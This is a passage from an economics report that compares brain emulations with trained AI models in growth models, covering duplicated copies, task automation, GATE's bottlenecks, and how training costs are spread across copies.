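Hanson imagined emulations that run about 260 times as fast as a person. The hardware for one of them could instead run about 260 at normal speed and do roughly the same amount of work in a day. Having a trained AI reason for longer, by contrast, reduces the total amount of work but improves its quality. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much computing per task improves performance as much as three to ten times as much computing in the initial training, though the gains often level off after a few such increases.

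Users can also choose how much to spend on each task, perhaps a thousand times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one. The number of copies of a reasoning model that a data centre can run therefore depends on the work they do, and the same data centre may run millions of copies doing clerical work or a few thousand doing mathematics. Ord adds that the first systems to match people at a job may for a time cost more than the people do. In that case the population explosion would not begin until chips became cheaper or software improved.

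### A thousand copies of one lawyer

All of these formulas add up copies as if they were different people. Hanson already doubted this in his 1994 essay. He conceded that a large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which could put them at a disadvantage in trades where creativity is valued. But he thought many standardised workers might have an advantage in many other trades, such as contract law, especially in building a reputation, because a client who had been happy with one copy would know what to expect from the others.

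A thousand copies of one lawyer may be worth a thousand lawyers for some tasks but not for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that the replication argument works for ordinary production but not for research, because a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless. The copies can all do useful work if a thousand clients each need a contract, but if one client wants a new legal argument, they may all produce the same one.

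Copies also share their mistakes. If a lawyer misunderstands a statute, a thousand copies of her will make the same error in every contract they write. Current AI models have this problem even when different companies build them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

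The cost of shared errors can be calculated for a group that pools its judgements. If any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then N members are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, a thousand forecasters are worth 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2, a thousand people are worth only five. Copies come off worse, but the right comparison is with five independent minds and not a thousand, since people also read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes.

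In the main experiment of *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), up to 30 copies of a small open model answered questions, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Judged by the variety of their answers, 30 copies were worth about 1.2 independent agents on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on mathematics problems. Discussion was partly responsible, since 30 copies were worth about six independent agents on the mathematics problems when each reconsidered only its own answer.

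Variety is an imperfect measure, because a team whose members all give the right answer also scores low. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar ceiling when they measured how often copies were right or wrong together. Mixing models from different families was the only remedy they tried that raised the ceiling. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns in mixed teams as well.

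Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Trammell, however, expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, because an artificial network is much easier to modify than a brain. Hanson hoped for similar variety among uploads. Copies diverge as soon as they have different experiences, and he thought that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different.

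Growth models mostly ignore diversity in ordinary production, where each machine worker counts in full. In research, they allow for duplicated effort through λ, the exponent on research effort in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. A thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Tadepalli calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, and Whitfill and Wu call it a parallelization penalty. Both assume it is at most 1.

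Nobody has measured λ for copies. Chan and colleagues use 1.4, an average of estimates from three fields of AI research, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Those estimates come from counts of published researchers, who had different teachers, tastes and blind spots. A thousand instances of one model might duplicate each other's work far more often, or less often if they share notes and divide the work better than people do.

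Trammell argues that no fixed λ can be right for very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that enough of them could achieve any speed of progress. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and somebody has to divide up the work and put it back together. These constraints limit how many researchers can be useful at once, though better coordination methods can raise the limit. Trammell suggests measuring this limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

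Counting copies as a population also requires that enough weak workers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard research equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli's own model therefore divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do, however many copies a company runs.

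## Whole human minds or separate tasks

The whole-mind assumption gives each machine worker one person's full range of abilities. An emulation of a contract lawyer, for example, could draft a contract, calm an angry client, notice a missing signature, and retrain as an accountant if contract law stopped paying. Under this assumption, machine workers need no separate breakthrough for each occupation, and they can enter every job at once as soon as they cost less than people.

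This assumption implies a sudden transition, as the subtitle of Hanson's 1994 essay, "The crack of a future dawn", suggests. He later called emulation an "all-or-nothing" technology on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and expected cheap emulations to displace nearly all human workers within a short period. A brain model that only half works would not be able to do half the jobs. His simplest growth model has the same jump, with machine workers arriving all at once, but does not involve brain emulation.

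Hanson did not think automation happened that way. In the same paper's second model, computers take over jobs one at a time, as they do in nearly all later growth models of AI.

### The border job

In Hanson's second model, jobs lie along a line from 0 to 1, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage over computers. In job θ, one person does as much as a(θ) units of computing, so the work done in that job is

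f(θ) = a(θ) × h(θ) + m(θ)

where h is the human labour in the job and m is the computer labour. People and computers are perfect substitutes within a job. Between jobs they are complements, since each job makes the others more valuable.

An employer with a vacancy in job θ can hire one person or buy a(θ) units of computing. Computing is the better deal wherever a(θ) is smaller than the ratio of a person's wage to the earnings of one unit of computing. At the border job, b, the two options are equally good:

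a(b) = human wage / earnings of one unit of computing

Computers do every job below the border and people do every job above it. If a person costs 30 times as much as a unit of computing, computers fill all the jobs in which a person is worth fewer than 30 units. As computing gets cheaper, that ratio rises and the border moves up the line.

Computers and people each spread evenly over their own jobs, so the amount of computing per person is

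M / H = a(b) × b / (1 − b)

In Hanson's four-year example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters, so the term b / (1 − b) in this equation rises ninefold, from one-third to three. Hanson also supposes that the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. Multiplying the two increases gives the same 27-fold rise in machine workers per person as the earlier calculation.

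The speed of the transition depends on the threefold range, for which Hanson offers no evidence. If the human advantage were 300 times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, the transition would take about twelve years at the example's rates of output growth and price decline. Human wages fall by a quarter during Hanson's four years, even though output per person more than doubles, because the border ratio triples while earnings per unit of computing fall by three quarters.

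In Hanson's model, computers can do any job once they are cheap enough, and there is no single date when machine intelligence is invented. The jobs combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, so partial automation slows growth but doesn't cap it. If computers took half the jobs and then stopped taking more, Hanson's numbers would still give steady growth of 16 percent a year.

### Tasks that hold back growth

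Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a similar model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Each task needs either labour or capital, and the share of tasks that capital can do becomes capital's exponent in the production function. Output per person then grows at

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of general technology and α is the automated share. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of tasks and 3 percent when they do two-thirds. The mechanism is the same as in Hanson's continuum. Each task that machines take over shifts weight from an input that investment cannot increase to one that it can.

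Zeira's version conflicts with the historical record. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but in the United States they were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues fit the record better by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which makes the tasks hard to replace with one another. They call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest tasks limit total output.

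The economist William Baumol described the effect in 1967, and it is often called Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some goods very cheap, people buy more of them, but not enough to keep spending on them constant. The share of income spent on those goods falls, and more goes to whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. In the usual example, farming became enormously more productive and its share of output shrank towards zero.

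In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers keep the other two-thirds, and growth stays steady. Automation helps in this model mainly by freeing people to move into the tasks that machines cannot do. It raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour.

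The elasticity also determines how much automation is needed for explosive growth. If it is one, growth can accelerate without limit once machines do enough of the tasks in production and research, even if people still do the rest. If it is below one, machines must do every task, which turns the economy into the constant-returns case described earlier.

Even complete automation might leave output limited by the tasks that improve least. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly and face limits set by thermodynamics. If an AI system made some tasks infinitely productive, output would still depend on the essential tasks it could not improve. Economic growth did not accelerate during those decades, as one would expect if computing was not the scarce input. This does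 not show that growth would also fail to accelerate with machines that can do the scarce tasks themselves.

Later work varies this structure. Korinek and Suh order tasks by complexity and ask whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it doesn't, there may always be some work left for people. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop the weak-link argument and conclude that automation speeds up growth only slowly while people still perform essential tasks. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, and supplementary work, which is not.

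### GATE's two uses of compute

Most of these models don't explain why machines can do a given share of tasks. *GATE* (2025) makes the share depend on AI companies' spending. Its central quantity is effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations adjusted for software improvements that let each operation achieve more. Companies can use it for training or for inference, which have different effects on the economy.

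The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Tasks again lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the simplest first, and f is the automated share. It stays at its starting value until training compute reaches a threshold. Every tenfold increase beyond the threshold adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. A user of the model chooses how much compute full automation requires and how far below that amount the threshold lies. If AI starts with 10 percent of tasks and the threshold is five factors of ten below full automation, each tenfold increase adds 18 percentage points.

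Nobody has measured the starting share directly. *GATE* infers it by finding the value at which compute spending as a share of output is the same in the model as in the world.

Inference determines how many machine workers there are. For each task i that AI can do,

N_i = inference compute assigned to task i / compute that one worker needs for task i

Compute per worker rises exponentially from simple tasks to complex ones. Companies can also run a model for longer to get it to do somewhat harder tasks than its training alone would allow.

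People (L_i) and machine workers (N_i) add together within each task, just as they do in Hanson's border model. The tasks then combine into a single labour input, T, which produces output together with capital, K, and an optional fixed input such as land, F:

T = [ ∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di ]^(1/ρ)

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

For tasks that AI cannot do, N_i is zero. The parameter ρ measures how easily tasks can replace one another. It is always negative, so the elasticity of substitution is below one. General technology, A, is constant, so the acceleration has to come entirely from machine workers.

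An imaginary planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and inference. More inference puts more AI workers on tasks that AI can already do, but because the tasks are complements, each extra worker adds less than the one before. More training lets AI do new tasks and eases the shortage of people in the remaining ones, but leaves fewer AI workers today.

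In the model, displaced workers either move immediately to tasks that AI cannot do, which is the default assumption, or never find other work. These extremes were chosen because anything in between would make the planner's problem much harder to solve.

When f, the share of tasks that machines can do, reaches 1, a machine worker can replace a person in any task, and the economy behaves as if investors could simply buy labour. GATE's end point is therefore Hanson's simplest model. By this report's test, the whole-mind assumption counts as changed, because GATE replaces it with a share that grows with training compute, and machine workers can do the full range of human tasks only at the end.

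GATE also differs from Hanson's continuum in why some work is not yet automated. Hanson's employers can put a computer in any job if they pay enough, so the jobs left to people are those that are expensive to automate. In GATE, the planner cannot buy machine workers at any price for tasks beyond the reach of current models until someone trains a better model.

### How much the bottlenecks slow growth

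Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped develop GATE, were surprised by how little the weak links held growth back. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with GATE's default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

These results are compatible with the weak-link argument, because a weak link limits the level of output, and output can grow quickly on its way to that limit. The limit follows from GATE's equation for T. Suppose AI companies could supply unlimited machine workers for some share of tasks and none for the rest. The table shows how far the labour input could then rise above its level in an economy with no machine workers, using the default ρ of −0.65 (an elasticity of about 0.6). For comparison, it also gives the steady growth rate in Hanson's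 continuum if automation stopped at the same point.

| Share of jobs or tasks that machines do | Hanson: yearly growth if automation stops there | GATE: maximum labour input, if displaced people change tasks | GATE: maximum labour input, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 16% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 75% | 27% | 34 times | 8.4 times |
| 100% | 45% | No limit | No limit |

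If AI can do 30 percent of tasks, the maximum is about 2.5 times. Output can rise by the same factor if ordinary capital keeps pace and land is not a constraint, which is enough for about five years of growth at 20 percent. After that, further growth requires training models to do more tasks. Someone who expects AI to stall at 30 percent can therefore accept GATE's equations and expect only a short boom. In Hanson's model, the same stall would leave growth permanently higher.

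Potlogea and Ho thought the model's default results were too aggressive. They called its forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and tried three changes to lower it. In the first, the planner invests as if research were only a tenth as effective as it is, to imitate companies that cannot capture the benefits of their discoveries. In the second, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks. In the third, displaced workers cannot switch to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

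The model's weakest point is investment. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Making the planner undervalue research barely changes this figure, and adding investors' doubts lowers it only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something the model omits. If so, the growth forecasts are less reliable too, because they depend on the planner's enormous spending to automate tasks so quickly.

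Sceptics object that the model leaves out robots for manual work, delays in firms' adoption of new technology, and companies with the market power to restrict supply. Some AI researchers think the model is far too cautious, because AI in it cannot improve general technology and software cannot advance rapidly while the rest of the economy grows at a normal pace. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unjustified to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

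In his review for Epoch AI, Golub makes the more specific criticism that ρ never changes. An AI system that does routine work may at first make an experienced employee more valuable, but a better one may later supervise or replace that employee. A constant ρ cannot represent this switch, and Golub suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would not hold if ρ could change. He also notes that GATE has no new tasks, and suggests that people might, for example, find work as participants in trials of drugs developed by AI. New tasks that only people can do would keep the automated share below 100 percent for longer, and the last few percent matter most in a weak-link economy.

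### Uneven ability in late 2026

Two reports from November 2026 show how far trained models are from a whole human mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, including their spending and experiments. OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

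The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. Few employers would expect so wide a gap in one person's ability at two jobs in the same workplace, although someone who did the first reliably would not necessarily be good at the second.

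These are also tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably because they thought an agent might succeed, so the success rate on all of their work would probably be lower. The success rate on single tasks is a poor guide to success on whole projects. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and failures were independent, agents would finish it unaided only 2 percent of the time. In practice a researcher steps in when something goes wrong, so the researcher becomes the weak link that the task models describe.

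*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of models on work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather background material and use tools, as an employee would, and graders apply the standards that Epoch AI expects of human work. In the first round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

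*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

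A score of 82 percent with no task up to standard suggests that tasks have weak links inside them as well as between them. A research report that gets most things right but overlooks the main finding is worth much less than 82 percent of a good one. Epoch AI is a small organisation with unusual work, so the scores do not measure what share of the world's tasks AI can do. But they show that a model may be very capable by most measures while a person still has to do an essential part of the job.

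The results also raise a problem for models that rank tasks in a single order. In GATE, one number determines which tasks an AI system can do, so the better of two systems should be able to do everything the other can. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results and 17 points apart on its office work. Which of their predecessors led also depended on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

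Uneven ability across tasks matters less for total output than for any one company, because employers can use whichever model is best at each task. It matters more for forecasting, because if AI does not master tasks in a single order of difficulty, success at tasks that look difficult is poor evidence that AI can already do those that look easier.

### Whether emulations would still find work

Misha Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, thinks that if trained models end up doing most tasks, people are unlikely ever to employ emulations for the rest. The essay discusses a short story in which people run millions of copies of one man's scanned brain to drive vehicles, write reports and translate. Belkin observes that today's AI systems already match or exceed the fictional uploads at many of those tasks.

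Belkin's main premise is that evolution shaped the brain for survival rather than for modern work. A simulated brain would carry this "legacy code", and using one to write software would make as little sense as using people to do long division. Belkin also assumes that training can extract people's skills without simulating any particular person. Together, these premises imply that emulations would cost more than other ways of getting the same abilities.

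Hanson reaches the opposite conclusion in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, the Overcoming Bias post that calls emulation all-or-nothing. He wrote it well before the current generation of AI. Some old technologies survive beside new ones, as walking has beside cars and wood beside steel. He argues that this happens when the new technology's advantage varies a lot from use to use compared with its average size. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects brains to remain the best tool for part of it.

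In Hanson's account, people are losing mental work to computers partly because biological brains cannot move to faster hardware. Emulations could, so he expects them to win back many of the tasks people have lost. He adds that matching the brain at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments, because brains are unusually well integrated, while engineers build software from separate modules that are quick to write but decay as they age. He also assumes that no single team will suddenly discover how to build a system that can do nearly everything.

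Hanson had earlier given *The Age of Em* at least a 5 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in this post he raised that to 80 percent. He would consider the book relevant even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income soon after arriving. His prediction starts from the time when emulations become as cheap as a typical human worker, so it would not be wrong merely because that took a century.

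His premise about software has held up worst. It describes programs that engineers write in modules, whereas Belkin describes trained networks as grown from large amounts of data and computation. The premise about variety has held up better, as the uneven results from OpenAI and Epoch AI show.

Hanson's own border condition helps settle part of the disagreement. An emulation gets a job only if its advantage over a trained model exceeds the difference in cost. If the usual guess about the brain's computing needs is right, OpenAI's chips could supply roughly 20 times as many trained AI workers as emulations for the tasks GPT-5 had mastered in 2025. An emulation would have to be about 20 times as productive as a trained model to compete on those tasks, and Belkin is surely correct that it would not be.

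Wherever an employer still pays a person to do one of the remaining mental tasks, an emulation of that person could do the same work. The employer would prefer the emulation if it cost less and customers did not insist on a human. Belkin's "ever" therefore requires either that trained models take over all such work before emulations become cheaper than people, or that emulations never become that cheap. The brain's being poorly designed on average does not guarantee either.

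In weak-link models, the few tasks that people still do can earn most of the income. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, people earn two-thirds of all income while doing almost none of the tasks. Emulations introduced into such an economy could take on all the remaining tasks at once and remove the bottleneck, and the first emulations would be extremely well paid. But trained models are far ahead of emulations. The success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven months, while brain mapping has reached the fruit fly. Hanson's forecast now depends on trained models remaining unable to do some valuable mental work until a human brain can be scanned and run.

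## Who pays for training

An emulated lawyer and a trained model could each draft a contract on their first day at work, because somebody has already paid for what they know. The cost of producing such a worker has three parts: creating a general mind that can read, reason and follow instructions, teaching it a job, and copying the result. Copying costs almost nothing for either kind of worker, although every copy needs hardware to run on. The two differ in the cost of the general mind and the job training.

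An emulation gets its general mind from a person whom parents and schools spent twenty years or more raising. The company that scans that person's brain does not repay them. It has to pay for the scan, but Hanson thought in 1994 that uploads would displace other workers even if scanning were very expensive, only more slowly. A trained model also inherits text that people wrote for other purposes, but its developer has to buy a great deal of computing to turn that text into a general mind.

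### Job training in the emulation economy

In the simplest version of Hanson's growth model, a machine worker costs as much as the computer it runs on, so all three parts of the bill are zero. The fullest version prices software by the unit, so a thousand workers need a thousand times as much of it as one, and investors still have no cost that they pay once and spread over every copy. From the start, though, the upload scenario counted the cost of teaching a job, so emulation economics did not neglect training.

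The contract lawyer in the 1994 essay is a special case, because she learned law before she was scanned. Hanson also considered trades in which no upload has any training. A copy will learn such a trade if the wage exceeds an upload's minimum by enough to pay for the lessons and somebody will lend the money. Hanson compared the economics to those of software, where a large initial cost is recovered by selling well above the cost of one more copy. A family of copies might price its labour the same way to recover the cost of training. Unlimited copying would push the price back down, so some families might decide centrally how many copies to make. He also thought that an upload might go crazy or learn less easily after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, in which case investment in training might be limited to backups saved at a younger age.

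Hanson later put this into a formula, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing his book. Once factories can make the hardware quickly, the wage in each type of job must fall to

hardware + (cost of training for the job / number of trained copies) + premium

The hardware cost is the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one brain. The premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

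The price of an emulated worker has to exceed the cost of her hardware, or no company can recover what it spent on training. Suppose the hardware for one emulated lawyer costs $15,000 a year, training her before copying her costs $300,000, and clients want 1,000 lawyers for one year. A single company can cover its costs by charging $15,300 per lawyer. If a second company trains its own lawyer and takes half the market, each has to charge $15,600. If they then undercut each other until the price falls to $15,000, each loses the $300,000 it spent on training. The second company will therefore pay for training only if it expects the price to stay far enough above the hardware cost to recover that money.

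### What a general mind costs

Developers of trained models have to pay for the general mind themselves. The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

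Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, about 23 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12 percent of it on final runs. The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run from the number of operations, the price of renting chips and the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice.

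OpenAI's spending has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projected figure of $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly that year between R&D and running models for users, and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the split stayed even, R&D would get about $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

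A human upbringing lasts for a career, whereas developers have to pay to train a new general-purpose model every few months. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model performance for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A model can still earn money after losing the lead, so seven weeks understates its commercial life. But users soon have cheaper alternatives. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October.

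Rapid progress also limits how long a developer should spend on one run. Epoch AI calculates that a run should last no more than about nine months, because a run that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, will overtake a longer one. The longest runs have lengthened by about 40 percent a year since 2020, and on current trends they will reach that limit around 2027. Developers could then keep scaling only by using more chips at once, which costs more per month.

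### Few copies and many

A fixed cost matters less as the workforce grows, because it is spread over more copies. The table shows how much each copy must earn above its hardware costs to recover the fixed cost in one year, both for the hypothetical lawyer with $300,000 of job training and for a trained model that cost $5 billion to develop.

| Copies at work | Emulated lawyer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
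| 10 | $30,000 | $500 million |
| 1,000 | $300 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 30 cents | $5,000 |
| 100 million | Less than a cent | $50 |

If hardware costs $15,000 a year per copy in both cases, training adds less than 10 percent to the hardware cost once there are more than 200 copies of the lawyer, or 3.3 million copies of the model. An emulation could therefore serve a trade too small to repay the cost of developing a general model. In practice, a trained model serves many trades, which share the cost. If a better model replaces the $5 billion one after six months, each of a million copies has to bring in $10,000 at an annual rate to cover training, instead of the $5,000 needed if the model lasted a year.

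So far, developers have raised the fixed cost of training as use grows, so it hasn't faded away as the last row of the table suggests it would. In 2025, OpenAI spent about one dollar on R&D for every dollar of computing that ran its models, however many workers one counts. At Anthropic, the ratio in early 2026 was closer to two dollars of R&D for each dollar spent running its models.

Anthropic's figures show how gaining customers can help a company with large fixed costs. In early 2025 it spent about $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and by the second quarter of 2026 this had fallen to 48 cents. Over the last year of that period, its compute costs quadrupled while revenue grew almost fifteenfold. Some of the change presumably also came from better models, which customers will pay more for.

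### Train once, deploy many

Developers have good reason to keep raising the fixed cost of training. Training improves every copy of a model, so it is worth spending far more on training one model than on training one person. Erdil and Besiroglu derived this in a 2025 article for Epoch AI from what they call the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI models.

Let T be the compute that a developer spends on training a model, I the compute it spends on running the model, and f(T, I) the resulting output. The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much:

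f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute, which depends on how well trained the model is. The other assumption is that a developer can make up for less training by using more compute at the time of use. If it divides training compute by any number x, output stays the same as long as it multiplies inference compute by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Developers trade training compute against inference compute in several ways. They reduce inference compute by training a small model for longer than usual, or by training it on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. They reduce training compute by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. The parameter c is the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that make up for one tenfold cut in training compute. Erdil and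 Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The estimate Ord cites for reasoning models implies a value between 1 and about 2.

Because the second equation holds for every x, it holds when x equals T. Training compute then becomes 1, and the first equation gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. A developer that doubles its number of chips can double both I and T, which multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. Output therefore quadruples when c is 1 and rises about 2.8-fold when c is 0.5.

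The article illustrates this with four models. Model A uses 10^26 operations for training and the same number for inference. That much training costs about $250 million at the midpoints of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for chip prices and utilisation. Model B has the same training as A but runs twice as many copies, so it produces twice as much. Model C also produces twice as much as A, but does so with twice the training and the same amount of inference. Model D doubles both training and inference, and produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute.

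This strengthens the case for explosive growth, even in Hanson's conservative growth model, whose exponents add up to only 0.77. If machine labour is proportional to I × T^c and c is 1, labour's exponent of 0.25 counts twice. The total becomes 1.02, just enough for growth to accelerate even without better general technology or cheaper computers. The total exceeds 1 only if c is above 0.92, and the true value of c could plausibly be above or below that, so this mechanism alone does not settle whether Hanson's economy would have increasing returns.

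### An economy that makes chips

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a toy economy in which AI systems make computer chips and nothing else. K is the number of chips, a share q of them trains models, and the rest run models that produce more chips:

growth of K per unit of time = (1 − q) × K × T^c

growth of T per unit of time = q × K

Every time K doubles, T eventually doubles as well, and this multiplies the growth rate of K by 2^c. Growth therefore keeps accelerating.

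The same equations describe emulations if T is fixed. An emulation copies a person who has already grown up, so extra compute can't add to that person's upbringing, and more chips can only mean more copies. Setting c to zero has the same effect, because more training then adds nothing to output. In both cases, K grows in proportion to itself, so its growth is exponential.

The next table compares the two economies. Both start with one chip and T equal to 1. In the trained economy, c is 1 and half of the chips do training, as in the article's example. In the emulation economy, every chip runs workers because there is nothing to train. The unit of time is how long a working chip initially takes to produce another.

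| Doubling of the chip stock | Time taken with trained models | Time taken with emulations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Fifth | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The emulation economy grows faster at first because it does not have to set chips aside, and it stays ahead until shortly after the third doubling. The trained economy then takes a growing lead, and its equations give an infinite number of chips after about 3.1 units of time.

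A real emulation economy would not have a c of exactly zero. If a billion copies will inherit a lawyer's education, it is worth educating her far better than any human lawyer, or training a hundred candidates and copying the best. Hanson expected the first emulation in a trade to come from the person best suited to it, so that the typical worker would be as capable as the best humans. But his argument about aging minds implies a limit on how much training one brain can absorb, and the best candidate is still human. Job training therefore gives emulations only a few steps of the same kind of increasing returns, after which growth is exponential. The later work keeps Hanson's assumption that copies inherit their training but drops his assumption that the general mind is free and fixed. Instead, a developer must pay for the general mind and can always buy more of it.

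### How far the increasing returns go

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that more training compute can make up for less inference compute, or the reverse, only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Their result holds despite this limit, because a developer that increases both together can keep the ratio of training to inference compute within fixed bounds where the trade still works.

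Even then the increasing returns must end at some point. Every product needs some minimum amount of computing, and a model cannot write an original word with less than about one arithmetic operation. If output per chip rose forever, the computing used per product would eventually fall below that minimum. For any given task, further training presumably stops improving the model at some point. The argument therefore implies increasing returns for some number of doublings, but the equations do not determine how many. The limit may come much sooner for drafting standard contracts than for research.

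Some of the other assumptions are unrealistic, as the article acknowledges. Chips in the toy economy never wear out, and all output goes into making more chips. Prices stay constant, although quadrupling the number of contracts is unlikely to quadruple their total value to clients. Output rises in proportion to the number of copies, which is doubtful for research, where copies may duplicate one another's work.

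The toy economy's training compute also accumulates indefinitely, as if a single model trained forever. Real developers often start a new model from scratch. If every generation did so and trained for a fixed period, growth would still accelerate, because each run would use more chips than the last, but the chip stock would no longer become infinite in finite time.

### Training and running models on the same chips

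Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to a common story in which a developer trains an AI researcher on a large cluster of chips and then runs millions of copies on the same cluster. If the copies occupy the chips, the developer has nowhere to train the next generation. The article suggests that a more reasonable division of the chips is about 60 percent for customers, 30 percent for training and 10 percent for experiments, and calls these extremely rough guesses.

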